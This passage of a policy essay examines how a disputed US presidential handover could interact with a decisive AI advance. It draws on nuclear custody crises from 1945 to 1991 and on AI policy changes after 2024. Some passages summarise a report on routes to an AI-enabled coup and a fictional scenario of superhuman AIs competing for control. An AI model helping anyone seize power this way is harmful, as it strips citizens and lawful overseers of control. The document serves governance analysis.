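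The company may refuse, as Anthropic did over mass surveillance. Its staff may also refuse even if the managers agree, though there is little evidence of how well a staff refusal would work. *Washington wakes to the politics of doom* (Tharp, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His resignation attracted great attention in Washington, but it was one person's protest against the companies' race to build more capable AI, not a refusal to carry out a government order. Many engineers refusing at once could stop a project that still needed them. They would have much less leverage once AI research was fully automated, and Davidson and colleagues expect strikes in general to become less effective as AI replaces workers.

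In early 2029, though, humans would probably still keep data centres running, so a strike could leave the company without its computers for days. So far, opponents of data centres have relied mainly on voting. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into their city's charter in November 2026, according to Merchant. If many people no longer trusted elections, a country would have fewer peaceful outlets of this kind.

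A threatened company would ask for protection, and in serious unrest the president might send troops. Their deployment could settle who controls the AI without any order about AI. Soldiers who guard a building also decide who enters it, so a claimant who commanded them could keep out the other side's inspectors or the company's own engineers.

Unrest may also leave the government too busy to supervise AI, because only a few senior people do this work. In October 2026, the administration's Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting, commissioned a report on AI risks and asked one official, Emil Michael, to set up a system for reporting incidents, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). If riots occupied the same officials for a month, they could easily be slow to act on a laboratory's warning.

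Protests about AI can draw politicians' attention to the laboratories, rather than away from them as protests over a stolen election do. In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario, deaths in an intensive care unit set off anti-AI protests in several states. The White House sends more staff to oversee the companies, and Congress requires them to give the Department of Energy their model weights for security testing. This is only a story, but the difference between the two kinds of protest is plausible.

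### Would the dispute end before AI mattered?

A sceptic could accept that AI will eventually be powerful and still doubt that it could affect a dispute lasting 74 days, because people, not AI models, control weapons, bank accounts, courtrooms and voting records. O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about AI in government, acknowledge that it has not yet transformed the executive branch and that officials adopt software slowly and clumsily. On this view, governors certify the results, the Supreme Court rules, soldiers obey the winner, and the new administration deals with the laboratory's discovery as an ordinary problem.

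Much of the coup report supports the sceptic. Three of its four routes to a coup through military AI require an army that has already automated part of its forces. The fourth, secretly building a private force, would require factories and therefore time. Davidson and colleagues also note that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to the institutions and expect others to do the same. The armed forces will still rely on human soldiers in January 2029 unless they change much faster than they usually do.

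The sceptic's argument is weaker for hacking and false information, since an attacker does not have to wait for the target to adopt anything. Governments can also put existing tools to use quickly. In early 2025, soon after Trump returned to office, his Department of Government Efficiency used Llama 2, a freely available model, to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning. This is far less than taking over a country, but it shows how quickly a new administration can apply AI to its own staff.

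So a system that arrived in December would probably not decide by force who became president. It could still disrupt the process, and both sides might behave more recklessly if they *believed* it would soon be decisive. Herd's argument would also be stronger if ability turned into power slowly, because the winner would then have most of a four-year term to use the system. If ability turned into power quickly, access to the system in December would matter more than the choice of nominee.

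The speed of AI progress probably matters more here than its date. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* is set in 2027, but its writers think events would unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035 if progress were equally fast. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, wants the development of superintelligence to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of one year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A ten-year advance would include at least two presidential elections, so it would certainly overlap with a handover. But each election would decide less, and a loser would have more reason to wait for the next one.

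Several observations before 2029 would help to show which view is right.

| What to watch | Suggests that ability becomes power quickly | Suggests that it happens slowly |
|---|---|---|
| The leading laboratory's advantage | It grows rapidly once AI does most of the research | Competitors match each new model within a few months |
| AI in the army and agencies | Systems carry out orders without a person approving each step | Officials still make and carry out the decisions |
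| Hacking | AI breaks into well-defended military networks within days | Defenders repair most flaws before anyone uses them |
| Courts | Agencies complete automated actions before a judge can suspend them | Agencies stop when a judge tells them to |
| Staff refusals | A project continues after many of its engineers leave | The project stops until they return |

A widening gap between a laboratory's internal and released models would probably give the earliest warning, but outsiders can't see it while the laboratory keeps its best model private. Court records and military contracts are easier to check, though they may reveal a change only after it has happened. Davidson and colleagues propose that laboratories regularly tell legislators from both parties how far their internal models are ahead of their released ones. Officials could then notice a widening gap before the campaign began.

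## What happened when nuclear weapons and changes of power coincided

No country has yet had a contested succession during a decisive AI advance, but several have had political crises while building, testing or guarding nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013) collects studies of how governments kept control of their arsenals during such crises. Tertrais counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons. Four of them (France, China, the Soviet Union and Pakistan) have had upheavals that affected the security or control of their weapons.

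In the same book, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan suggest asking how near a close call came to disaster, whether a safeguard or good luck prevented it, and what the organisation changed afterwards. These questions also apply to two American cases in which the change of president was lawful and nobody tried to seize a weapon.

### April 1945: Truman learns about the bomb

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Harry Truman, who had been vice president for 82 days, became president that evening. According to *President Truman is briefed on Manhattan Project* (2009), a HISTORY.com article, Roosevelt had never told him about the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. As a senator, Truman had noticed some of the programme's unexplained spending, but he stopped asking about it at the request of Secretary of War Henry Stimson.

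Stimson mentioned the project soon after Truman took office, but gave few details. On 24 April, he wrote to ask for a meeting, explaining that he had not urged one earlier because the new president was under so much pressure (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945). The next day, Stimson and General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, gave Truman a full account. Stimson predicted that the United States would probably have a weapon that could destroy a city within four months, and that other countries would almost certainly catch up eventually (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

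Groves and the army kept control of the bomb throughout the transition, and nobody disputed Truman's authority. His thirteen days without a proper briefing did little harm because the first test was still almost three months away. If Roosevelt had died in late July, Truman would have had about two weeks to learn what the weapon was and decide whether to use it. Only luck prevented this, since no rule required anyone to brief a vice president.

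Even after the briefing, Truman mostly left the existing plans alone. In May he approved a committee to advise on using the bomb and on controlling atomic energy after the war, but Groves later described Truman's decision on the bomb as one of not interfering. By the end of July, the president was following the project's schedule. On 30 July, Stimson told him that the work was "progressing so rapidly" that his public statement had to be ready by 1 August (*Stimson Memorandum to Truman*). According to Prologue Magazine's *Release When Ready* (2005), Truman, who was at the Potsdam conference near Berlin, approved the press release in a handwritten reply but asked for it to go out no sooner than 2 August, after the conference.

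The army's order of 25 July also let crews drop further bombs as soon as they were ready. A crew dropped the second bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August without a new decision by Truman. The next day, he ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission. By then he had held full legal authority over the bomb for almost four months, but its use had mostly followed other people's plans.

### November 1952: a hydrogen bomb test before an election

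The United States exploded its first full-scale hydrogen device at Eniwetok, a Pacific atoll, on 1 November 1952. It was still 31 October in Washington, four days before Dwight Eisenhower won the presidential election. The explosion was almost 700 times as powerful as the one at Hiroshima. Engineers had set the approximate date long before the campaign. A year earlier, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (1951) had told the Pentagon that a special group at the Los Alamos laboratory was preparing a device for the autumn of 1952.

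That spring the State Department had appointed a panel on disarmament under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led Los Alamos during the war. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list the other members as Vannevar Bush, the chief organiser of American wartime science, Allen Dulles of the CIA, Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and John Dickey of Dartmouth College. The panel wanted Truman to postpone the test.

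One of their arguments was that the next president should decide whether to hold the test, because he would have to live with its consequences. Bush took this argument to Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Two years later, Bush told a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance that it had been "utterly improper" to present an incoming president with a completed test.

The panel also saw a chance to agree with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Neither country had tested one yet, and each could detect such a large explosion from far away, so the agreement would need no inspectors on the other side's territory. After an American test, the Soviets would have little reason to stop before testing their own, and they might learn something about the design from the fallout.

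The panel also thought waiting would do little harm, because the United States already had a large stockpile of ordinary atomic bombs. The hydrogen device weighed about 80 tons, so no aircraft could have carried it. Officials expected hydrogen bombs to enter the stockpile only about 18 months after a successful test.

Truman had decided in January 1950 to pursue the hydrogen bomb, and most of his officials saw no reason to stop. They feared that the Soviets were working on one too, and Defense Secretary Robert Lovett firmly opposed postponement. About 11,000 people were involved in the Pacific operation. Truman wanted a technical reason to delay the test by a few days, until after the election, but he did not want to order a delay. The Atomic Energy Commission sent commissioner Eugene Zuckert to Eniwetok to see whether a short postponement was practical. Forecasters expected good weather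 on 1 November but were unsure about the following days, so Truman let the test go ahead. Eisenhower learned the test's result about a week after winning the election.

McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, argued thirty years later in The New York Review of Books that the government may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. He also pointed out that few people had taken part in the debate, because almost everything about it was secret. Because of that secrecy, voters did not know there was a choice to consider.

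The opportunity may have been smaller than Bundy thought. Joseph Stalin was still alive, and the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The argument for letting Eisenhower decide does not depend on Stalin, however. Eisenhower might well have ordered the same test in the spring of 1953. If he had, letting him choose would have delayed the test by a few months and added the expense of keeping the task force ready or bringing it back.

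### April 1961: a nuclear device during a revolt

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals began a coup in Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. At Reggan, far to the south in the Sahara, a team of soldiers and civilian engineers was preparing France's fourth nuclear test. They had planned it for 1 May because the device was not yet ready.

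De Gaulle learned of the revolt early on 22 April, and by the next day Paris had ordered the team to explode the device on or after the 24th. General Maurice Challe, one of the four rebels, telephoned General Jean Thiry, a fellow air force officer who commanded the test team, and asked him to hold off. According to the physicist Yves Rocard, Challe said of the bomb, "keep it for us, it will always be useful". Thiry gave a vague answer.

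The army's regional commander then sided with the rebels, and his headquarters told every unit in the Sahara to obey Challe. The Reggan base took orders from Paris about the tests but answered to the regional command for law and order. Its staff therefore had two chains of command to choose between, and some soldiers there openly sympathised with the revolt.

Witnesses disagree about whether Thiry supported the rebels for about a day or merely waited to see who was winning. His engineers urged him to go ahead with the test, partly because the desert heat was making their instruments unreliable and partly because they feared for the device. He set the test for dawn on 25 April. In one account, an armed convoy set out for the test site with nothing on board, while an engineer drove the bomb's core there in his small Citroën.

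The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. in a sandstorm, with a yield of about one kiloton instead of the 6 to 18 the engineers expected. Nobody at the base knew that the rebel generals had given up about four hours earlier.

Historians disagree about why de Gaulle hurried. In 1968 the strategist Donald Brennan, relying on an unnamed French official, wrote that France had exploded the device to keep it from the rebels. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins once repeated this story, but in 2008 he dismissed it as a rumour after talking to former French intelligence officials. He later wrote a book about the episode. According to RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013), the generals "conceivably might have ended up with a nuclear device".

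Tertrais thinks both the traditional story and Jenkins's dismissal of it are too simple. Three men who had worked closely with de Gaulle recalled that he wanted to show the rebels and the world who was in charge. Tertrais argues that de Gaulle would have ordered the team to destroy the device at once if he had mainly feared a theft. But fear of capture did influence the timing at Reggan. Tertrais's explanation fits most of the evidence, though much of that evidence is memories recorded decades later. One of the three men, the former defence minister Pierre Messmer, also said in 1992 that he knew of no rebel pressure to stop the test.

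The rebels could not easily have used the device as a weapon because it needed automatic equipment in a tower about 50 km from the stores. It would have been useful to them as a symbol or in bargaining, but Tertrais found no evidence that the generals planned to send troops to seize it. The test did harm people nearby. Jadaliyya (2022) describes how almost 200 French soldiers took part in exercises close to the explosion, some in trenches and others in tanks that drove towards its centre. It adds that most French accounts give little attention to Algerian workers and residents.

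Pauly and Sagan conclude that the fate of the device depended on Thiry, who seriously considered the rebels' request. No safeguard would have prevented him from granting it.

### August 1991: the Soviet nuclear briefcase

On 18 August 1991, senior Soviet officials isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty giving the Soviet republics more power. The plotters included the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov. They cut Gorbachev's telephone lines at about 4:30 p.m. and kept him from the *Cheget*, a portable console through which he could authorise a nuclear launch. The next day they had the console and its operators brought to Moscow. Gorbachev regained control about 73 hours after losing it, once the coup had collapsed.

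Yazov and the chief of the general staff each had their own console. As Nikolai Sokov describes the system, these consoles normally let them advise the president but not order a launch. If the president's console stayed out of contact for long enough during an alert, the power to authorise a launch passed to them. The designers wanted the country to be able to retaliate if an attack killed its leader, but the system apparently had no way to distinguish a dead president from one whose own guards had cut him off.

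On the morning of 19 August, the plotters raised the alert level of the nuclear forces for several hours. A navigator at an air base near Khabarovsk, in the Soviet Far East, told Sokov that crews had loaded nuclear weapons onto their aircraft and had received envelopes with arming codes and targets. The air force commander, Yevgeni Shaposhnikov, openly opposed the coup, but the order bypassed him.

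This does not fit well with Tertrais's more comforting report, in his introduction to the book, that the heads of the three strategic services cut the plotters off from the command system. Both accounts may be partly true, since the alert came early in the coup and the commanders may have acted later. Much about the system remains secret. Sokov is unsure whether the plotters could have launched missiles without a warning of an attack, while Pauly and Sagan think it plausible that they could. A false alarm, or an American reaction to the alert, might have tested this.

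The Soviet government soon stripped the KGB of responsibility for protecting the president, and that December Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, put government communications under a separate agency. One disloyal official could no longer control both the president's guards and his telephones. As far as Sokov knows, nobody changed the arrangement of the three consoles.

### Informal checks in Washington

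American officials have also worried about the president himself. Shortly before Richard Nixon resigned on 9 August 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out any nuclear order from the president. Most of the evidence comes from later recollections, and no written instruction is known.

On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gathered the officers who would handle a launch order and reminded them that the procedure included him. The journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa reported this later that year. Milley told the Senate that he had only reviewed the normal procedure, and that he was in the chain of communication but not the chain of command.

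The constitutional objection is that neither man had the right to veto a president's orders. The Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and federal law forbids the chairman to exercise military command. If a president is unfit, the Twenty-fifth Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer his powers. Officers must refuse illegal orders, but that does not entitle them to require in advance that somebody else approve a president's lawful ones. A general who can privately block a reckless president can also block a sensible one, and the public could not hold him to account.

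Defenders of such checks reply that a president can order a launch within minutes, far faster than the cabinet could meet. The nuclear expert Bruce Blair, whom Sokolski and Tertrais quote, doubted that any safeguards could reliably prevent misconduct "at the very apex of government". A law requiring a second official to confirm any launch not made in response to an attack would be more open than speaking privately with the duty officers. Some lawyers would still object that Congress cannot limit the president's command in this way.

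### What differed between the cases

The four main cases differed in who knew about the weapon, who held it, whom the holders obeyed, and whether anything forced a quick decision.

| | 1945 | 1952 | 1961 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Truman had a full briefing after 13 days | Eisenhower learned after the test | The rebels knew that a test was coming | The plotters helped to run the system |
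| Physical custody | The army's bomb project | A military and civilian task force | A mixed team at a remote base | Armed forces across the country |
| Custodians' loyalty | Nobody questioned it | Nobody questioned it | The commander hesitated | Senior commanders split |
| Could it wait? | Yes, but officials wanted to end the war | Yes, for months | Yes, though the heat was damaging instruments | Yes; nobody was attacking |

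In 1945 and 1952, the loyalty of those in charge of the weapons was not in doubt, so the main problem was whether the new president had a real choice. Truman learned about the bomb so late that his choice was limited, and Eisenhower had no choice about the first hydrogen bomb test. In 1961 and 1991, the rivals for power already knew enough about the weapons, and the outcome depended on which orders the officers followed.

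Waiting was physically possible in every case. The officials who refused to wait had different reasons, including war, the weather, a show of authority and the plotters' fear of foreign interference. It is therefore worth asking the reason for a deadline before accepting that a new leader has no time to decide.

Four cases, none of which involved a nuclear disaster, cannot show how risky such moments are, but they can help identify weak points. In his preface, Sokolski warns against drawing specific policies from these histories, because the people and the technology differed so much each time.

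### How far the comparison with AI holds

Nuclear weapons and AI differ most obviously in ownership. From 1946, American law made the government the sole owner of the material for bombs, and soldiers or government contractors guarded the finished weapons. Private companies own most frontier AI systems and hold the weights. The custodians in a dispute over AI would mostly be managers and engineers, who have sworn no oath to the Constitution and have no military code that defines which orders they should refuse. They can also resign, which Thiry could hardly have done in the middle of a revolt. If a reluctant engineer resigns, a more willing colleague may be left in charge.

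Custody of AI is also harder to verify than custody of warheads, because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Warhead designs can be copied too. The network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan copied three and passed at least one to Libya. But a country with a design still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium to build a bomb. The closest equivalent for a stolen AI model is a large supply of advanced chips, which more organisations have.

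A captured AI model would also be usable sooner than a captured nuclear weapon. The French rebels would have needed either the tower at the test site or months of engineering to detonate the bomb. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had missiles on its territory but couldn't launch them, and Russian experts thought Ukraine would need nine months to gain operational control. Thieves with enough computers could probably run a stolen model within days.

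The other large difference is that people use AI systems every day, while armies keep warheads in storage for decades. Everyone would notice a nuclear explosion, but because AI use is routine, a claimant's attempt to find weaknesses in a rival's network might look like ordinary security work. Switching off a widely used model would also interrupt the work of millions of people, whereas taking a warhead out of service inconveniences nobody outside the armed forces.

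These differences rule out some of the nuclear solutions. France removed the temptation at Reggan by exploding the only device there, but deleting one copy of a model achieves little if others exist. The test ban that Oppenheimer's panel hoped for would also work poorly for AI. It was appealing because a violation could be detected from thousands of kilometres away. A training run leaves no fallout, and a company can hide one among a data centre's ordinary work, so checking a promise to postpone one would require inspectors or monitoring of the computers.

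Someone should brief the people who may take over before they have to make any decisions, and this lesson of 1945 applies almost unchanged to AI. Truman had months before he had to decide, but automated AI research might leave a new president much less time. Davidson and colleagues propose regular briefings for legislators from both parties. These would help, because the information would not depend on one official choosing the right moment, as it did with Stimson.

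Reggan shows the danger of having a site report to two headquarters that may end up on opposite sides. A laboratory with government testers, military customers and export officials on site could face the same problem. It would help to specify in writing which office can give which order, and how staff should confirm that an order is genuine. This would not settle which claimant is president, but it would at least mean that a forged message or a phone call from an old colleague did not count as an order.

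The Soviet consoles show a risk of having emergency deputies. A law on AI might reasonably let another official act if nobody can reach the president, but if that power passes automatically, anyone who wants it has a reason to cut the president off. A better rule would require someone outside the deputy's control to confirm that the president is unavailable. Confirming this would take time, but if the order is only to pause an AI project, the delay matters less than it would in a nuclear attack.

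Preparations made before a crisis also worked better than improvised ones. In January 1990, after nationalists in Azerbaijan reportedly tried to seize nuclear weapons, the Soviet army hurriedly flew them out. It then withdrew its shorter-range weapons from most of the other republics, which left fewer places to guard when the country broke up in 1991. But the haste led to poor records and overcrowded storage sites. Before an election, a laboratory could similarly reduce the number of places that hold its best weights and check who has access, while it still has time to keep accurate records.

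Peter Feaver also concludes from the book's four countries that control of the weapons became a sign of who governed. AI could acquire the same meaning. A claimant might demand access to a laboratory mainly to look like the president, as de Gaulle used a bomb to show that he was still president. Feaver recognises that publicly treating custody of the weapons as proof of authority makes them more tempting to seize. It would be safer for officials to say in advance that possession of a frontier AI system proves nothing about who won.

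The 1952 argument for postponement applies only partly to AI. An outgoing president should not make an irreversible choice that his successor could make a few months later, if the delay would do little harm. Handing over the only protected copy of a model's weights, or starting a training run that might produce superintelligence, could be such a choice. An AI laboratory can usually resume a paused project, and it does not depend on good weather as the Pacific test did. But Truman could stop the American test by himself, since the government owned the device. A president in December 2028 would need the company's agreement or a clear legal power, and would have to judge whether competitors would use the pause to overtake the company.

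## What changes of government since 2024 did to AI policy

Since late 2024, several governments have changed or broken down while AI was improving quickly. None of these cases combined a disputed head of state with a decisive AI advance in the same country. The United States had the leading laboratories, but its presidential election was undisputed. The constitutional crisis in South Korea took place in a country without a frontier laboratory. The cases still show which AI policies outlast a change of government and how long it takes to replace the others.

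### The American handover of 2024–25

Kamala Harris conceded to Donald Trump on 6 November 2024, the day after the election, so it was clear who would take over. The handover lasted 76 days. On 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It solved about a quarter of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. This was a large advance at the time, though far from full automation of AI research. OpenAI at first gave access only to safety testers, then released a smaller version on 31 January 2025 and the full model on 16 April. The announcement therefore came under Joe Biden and the release under Trump, and OpenAI did not need permission from either president.

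| Date | Event | Connection with the change of president |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | None known |
| 13 January 2025 | Biden's Commerce Department issues a worldwide rule on chip exports | The end of the term probably hurried it |
| 14 January | Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres | Probably the same |
| 20 January | The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1 | Disputed |
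| 20 January | Trump revokes Biden's main AI order | Direct |
| 23 January | Trump orders a new AI plan within 180 days | Direct |
| 27 January | Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value | None; investors were reacting to DeepSeek |
| 13 May | Trump's Commerce Department abandons the chip rule | Direct |
| 23 July | The White House publishes the new plan, and Trump revokes the data-centre order | Direct |

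DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. The model's weights are public, and it roughly matched the best model that OpenAI had then released. Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, thought the timing was political and compared it with Huawei's launch of a new phone in 2023, while the American and Chinese governments were discussing export controls. The timing could also have been ordinary scheduling, since DeepSeek had released the model underlying R1 on 26 December and the Lunar New Year holiday was about to start. R1 did not cause Trump to revoke Biden's executive order on AI that day, because the Republican platform had promised six months earlier to repeal it.

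The timing of the change of government mattered much more for the chip rule. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced chips almost freely, limited sales to most other countries, and in effect barred sales to those under American arms embargoes, such as China. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful private models, which no earlier American rule had done. Officials gave companies 120 days to comment and prepare, and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the next administration might change the rule after reading the comments. Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it appeared and praised Trump's first-term policies, apparently already addressing the next president. Two days before companies had to comply, Trump's officials said they would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

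Revoking Biden's main AI order had a limited effect because the order was almost fifteen months old and agencies had finished most of the tasks it set them. Its reporting requirement for developers lapsed, but the Commerce Department had never finalized the proposed rule that would have made those reports regular. No federal requirement replaced it, and the voluntary early-access scheme of June 2026 came more than sixteen months after the revocation. A California law in force since January 2026 fills part of the gap by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

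Other policies survived. Biden's instructions on how federal agencies may use AI stayed in force until Trump's budget office replaced them on 3 April 2025. A 2020 statute required such instructions, so the new officials could rewrite them but not simply drop them. The new version kept each agency's chief AI officer and its public list of AI uses. The US AI Safety Institute, a small office that tests companies' AI models with their consent, lost its director in February. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, but it kept testing models.

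The companies mostly carried on as before. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, they had promised to publish safety frameworks describing what they would do if a model became dangerous. Meta published its framework on 3 February 2025 and Google updated its own the next day, although the new president had shown no interest in the promise. The same day, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Google could make both changes without outside approval. The new political climate may have influenced its decision to drop the pledge, but Google cited global competition and national security.

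### TikTok on the last day of Biden's term

During the same handover, several companies had to decide whether to obey a law in force or rely on the president-elect's word. The law concerned TikTok rather than frontier AI, but the companies' problem resembled the one the California laboratory would face in December 2028.

Congress voted in April 2024 to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it by 19 January 2025, the day before the inauguration. App stores and hosting companies that kept serving it faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January. The White House then said that, because of the timing, enforcement would have to fall to the next administration. TikTok wanted a firmer assurance that its suppliers would not be penalized, did not get one, and went offline late on 18 January.

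The next day, Trump posted that he would delay the ban by executive order and that no company would be liable for helping to keep TikTok running before he signed it. He had no official power until noon on the 20th. TikTok thanked him and came back within hours, so some of its suppliers had evidently accepted his word. But Apple and Google kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, after the new attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not face penalties.

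Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days, then repeatedly extended the delay while he arranged a sale. The statute was never repealed, but it had almost no effect for about a year. Companies with access to the same legal advice took different risks, even though nobody doubted who would be president the next day. If two people claimed the presidency, companies could rely much less on a promise not to prosecute, because the person making it might never control the Justice Department.

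### South Korea under acting presidents

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Enough members got into the building to vote the declaration down 190 to 0, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. Huge crowds demanded his removal. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, which suspended his powers, and the Constitutional Court removed him on 4 April 2025. Three people, one of them twice, served as acting president during the 172 days between the impeachment and Lee Jae-myung's inauguration on 4 June.

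This was a constitutional crisis with mass unrest, but not a contested succession. Although Yoon fought his removal in court and his guards blocked investigators' first attempt to arrest him, he did not try to issue orders as president after the impeachment.

South Korea's National Assembly passed one of the world's first general AI laws almost unanimously on 26 December 2024, during a political crisis. It impeached the acting president, Han Duck-soo, the next day. The law, called the AI Basic Act, makes companies label AI-generated content, manage the risks of very large models and take extra care with systems used in areas such as health and hiring.

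A committee had merged nineteen bills into South Korea's AI Basic Act and approved it on 26 November 2024, a week before martial law. The crisis therefore did not produce the law, and at most delayed the final vote by a few weeks. The parties could pass the Act despite their dispute over who should run the country because they agreed about AI. The new acting president, Choi Sang-mok, published it on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on schedule a year later.

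Choi, an acting president who had not been elected to the post, could have vetoed it. On the same day, he did veto another AI measure, a bill that would have stripped AI textbooks of their official status and let schools ignore them. His veto preserved that status for about half a year, until the Assembly passed the measure again in August 2025, after Lee had won the presidency.

DeepSeek released R1 while Choi was in charge. The Personal Information Protection Commission, which enforces South Korea's privacy law, questioned the company on 31 January about its handling of users' data. Several ministries blocked the app on their own computers in early February. On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on the commission's advice. It restored them on 28 April after changing its privacy policy. None of this required a presidential decision, because the commission already had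 its own legal powers. It had no comparable way to stop people from downloading the model's weights and running them at home.

Spending was slower. In February, Choi's government announced a plan to acquire 10,000 advanced AI chips within the year, but it needed extra money from the Assembly. The parties argued for months about a supplementary budget before passing it on 1 May, the day Han and Choi both resigned. The crisis probably contributed to the delay, although South Korean parties also argue over budgets in calmer years. Private companies carried on during the crisis, and LG released a new family of its EXAONE language models on 9 December, two days after the first attempt to impeach Yoon failed.

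### Canada's lost AI bill

In Canada, a political crisis ended a proposed AI law that nobody had specifically decided to drop. Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, C-27. The act would have imposed duties on the makers of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to 5 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue for the worst offences.

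On 6 January 2025, under pressure from his own party, Trudeau announced that he would resign. At his request, the governor general *prorogued* Parliament (ended its session) until 24 March. Prorogation cancels every government bill that has not passed, though the House of Commons can vote to revive such bills in the next session. Mark Carney became prime minister on 14 March and called an election on 23 March, the day before Parliament was due to return, so the next session never began.

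The prorogation legally ended Bill C-27, but the AI part of the bill might have failed even without the crisis. A committee had been working through the bill since the spring of 2024 without finishing, and a fight over government documents had blocked most business in the Commons since September. An election was also due by October 2025.

Carney won the election, so the same party stayed in power, but the change of leader was enough to change its approach to regulating AI. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that he would not bring the old bill back as it was, and the government introduced no replacement that year.

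Programmes that did not need a new law continued. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which had opened in November 2024, stayed open, and the government kept its C$2 billion programme to provide Canadian researchers and companies with computing power. In February 2025, while Parliament was closed, officials also restricted the DeepSeek app on government devices for privacy reasons.

### The US congressional elections of November 2026

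The most recent overlap is still unfolding. The elections took place on 3 November 2026. That autumn, AI systems proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and then the Riemann hypothesis. Neither proof had any known connection with the vote.

Alarm about AI before the election produced little legislation. In September, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders jointly urged the government to slow the AI race (Oliphant, *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, 2026). But the only step Congress could plausibly take before the vote was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

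The Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By 5 November, the Associated Press had called 240 House seats (218 make a majority) and 54 of the 100 Senate seats for them, according to *120th Congress* (America 2.0, 2026), an online tracker of threats to the result. Trump accepted the outcome on election night, telling the New York Times that he was "absolutely willing to accept those results" (*Trump says he will accept results of US midterm elections*, The Straits Times, 2026). He also said he expected to work with the Democrats. His tone was milder than before the election, when he had vowed to stop a Democratic Congress from advancing its agenda (Borbon, *Trump says he will accept US midterm results*, 2026).

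There were few legal challenges. The Justice Department had sued to block certification of Alaska's Senate race, but a judge dismissed the case on 1 November because the department lacked standing to sue. The department appealed. America 2.0 found no county that refused to certify its results and no wave of lawsuits after the vote. Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, promised to swear in every winner.

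The Democrats' large margin helped keep November 2026 calm. On the evening of 8 November, the count published with ABC News' *Congress returns for crowded lame-duck session* (2026) had the Democrat ahead by 637 votes in Alaska and by 2,574 in Mississippi, where state law provides for no recount. Those races could have caused bitter disputes if they had decided control of the Senate. Because they did not, the calm is only weak evidence of how the parties would behave after a presidential election that depended on one state. Trump also had less to lose by accepting this result than a presidential candidate would have by conceding, since he kept his own office.

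The new Congress takes over on 3 January 2027. Until then, the old one can still pass laws, and any bill it leaves unfinished lapses, much as C-27 did in Canada. Its most important AI measures are three bills on chip exports that congressional leaders want to attach to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, explains what they would do:

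- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and others as powerful, to China for at least 18 months. It would also let Congress block licences for other advanced chips within 30 days.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make such chips, and give allied countries 150 days to adopt similar controls.

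These bills predate the election. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had got the first of them into the Senate's version of the defence bill by mid-July (WBIW, 2026, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*), and within days Beijing was denouncing all three (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last missing approval on 3 December. Politico called this a "significant endorsement" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Leaders expected to publish the full defence bill within days.

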